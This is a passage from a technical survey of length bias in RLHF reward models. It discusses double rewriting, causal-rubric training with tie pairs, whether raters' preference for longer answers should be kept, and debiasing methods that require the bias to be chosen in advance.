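One of their examples also shows how hard it is to change length alone. In the short answer, regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds mentions of jogging, cycling, resistance training, cortisol and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. A person could reasonably prefer it for the added information or dislike it for the jargon. Double rewriting does not separate these effects from the effect of length.

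Reber and colleagues suspect that much of the reported length bias comes from poor measurement. When they compared the scores of naturally long and short answers, length seemed to affect several leading reward models much more than it did when they used double rewriting. One of these models was a revision of another, designed partly to remove length bias. They estimated that the revised model had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

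The same caution applies to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026). In a test on mathematical reasoning, its model gives preferred answers of every length nearly the same average score, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the averages. This is a good sign if long and short answers are equally good, but if they are not, an accurate model should score them differently.

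Other methods try to separate length from quality more directly. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, train on pairs designed to distinguish good content from wordiness. *CoLD* lets the model learn the length bias during training, then estimates how much length contributed to each score and subtracts that amount.

### Naming what matters instead

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to identify the qualities that should count, such as accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. Pairs of original and rewritten answers are used to train the reward model to reward these qualities, so the unwanted features don't have to be listed.

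A second set of pairs teaches it what to ignore. The researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label the result a tie. Neither answer is of any use there, so a difference in score must come from something else, such as length or formatting. For a pair with score difference $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

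which is lowest when $\Delta = 0$.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the method raised the accuracy of a model that compares answers in pairs from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that adds training pairs without separating wanted from unwanted qualities reached 82.5%. The new model also did better than the earlier one on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, including paraphrases and irrelevant additions, although its training included none of those alterations.

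Srivastava and colleagues also prove that training on such pairs can recover the true effects of the wanted qualities, even when there are many unwanted features. The proof assumes that the wanted qualities do not influence the unwanted features. This assumption often fails for length, because making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. The pairs with unrelated questions should help, but a flexible model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

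### When raters prefer longer answers

All these methods treat length as something to remove, but raters may prefer longer answers, in which case length influences the label directly. A Google DeepMind presentation on reward models presents two hypotheses, one with a causal arrow from an unwanted feature to the preference and one without. Evidence such as raters' comparisons of padded and unpadded versions of the same answer can help decide between them, but it can't show whether a reward model should copy a preference for length.

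Suppose raters in every environment choose the longer of two otherwise equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts their choices will score the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher. If the raters mistake length for care, the right difference is zero. If they find a slower explanation easier to follow, 0.41 may be right. The raters would make the same choices in every environment in both cases, so comparing environments cannot distinguish them.

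An invariance test would favour keeping length as a feature. If answers differ greatly in length in one environment but hardly at all in another, quality and length together will predict the raters' choices equally well in both, but quality alone will not. Adding a group of raters who ignore length would make the effect of length vary, but it wouldn't show which group the reward model should follow.

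Researchers differ on whether a reward model should keep raters' preference for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues use human judgements as the standard, so a reward model should prefer longer answers about as often as people do. Wang and colleagues draw a causal arrow from length to the human label but treat its effect as a bias to remove. Both positions are coherent, but they call for different reward models when raters like long answers. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true.

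### Choosing the aspect in advance

These penalties and edits all require someone to decide in advance what should not matter. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for this, noting that most address a single bias and require researchers to identify it and design a solution. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers several biases at once, but each needs its own measure. It counts characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, and markers for bold text, so any bias that nobody has thought to measure stays in the model.

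Sometimes the choice of aspect has to vary within a dataset. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) presents about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information. Each pair has a label, based on a policy developed with domain experts, for whether this information should affect a correct answer. A patient's age, for example, can change the right medical advice but not the answer to a sum. The paper's training method equalizes expected rewards only where the information should make no difference. Length would need similar distinctions, since a request for a one-line summary calls for a shorter answer than a request for a full explanation.

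If the researchers in the toxicity experiment had suspected before training that the classifier would rely on length, they could have recorded each comment's length and penalized the classifier for using it, without finding another environment.
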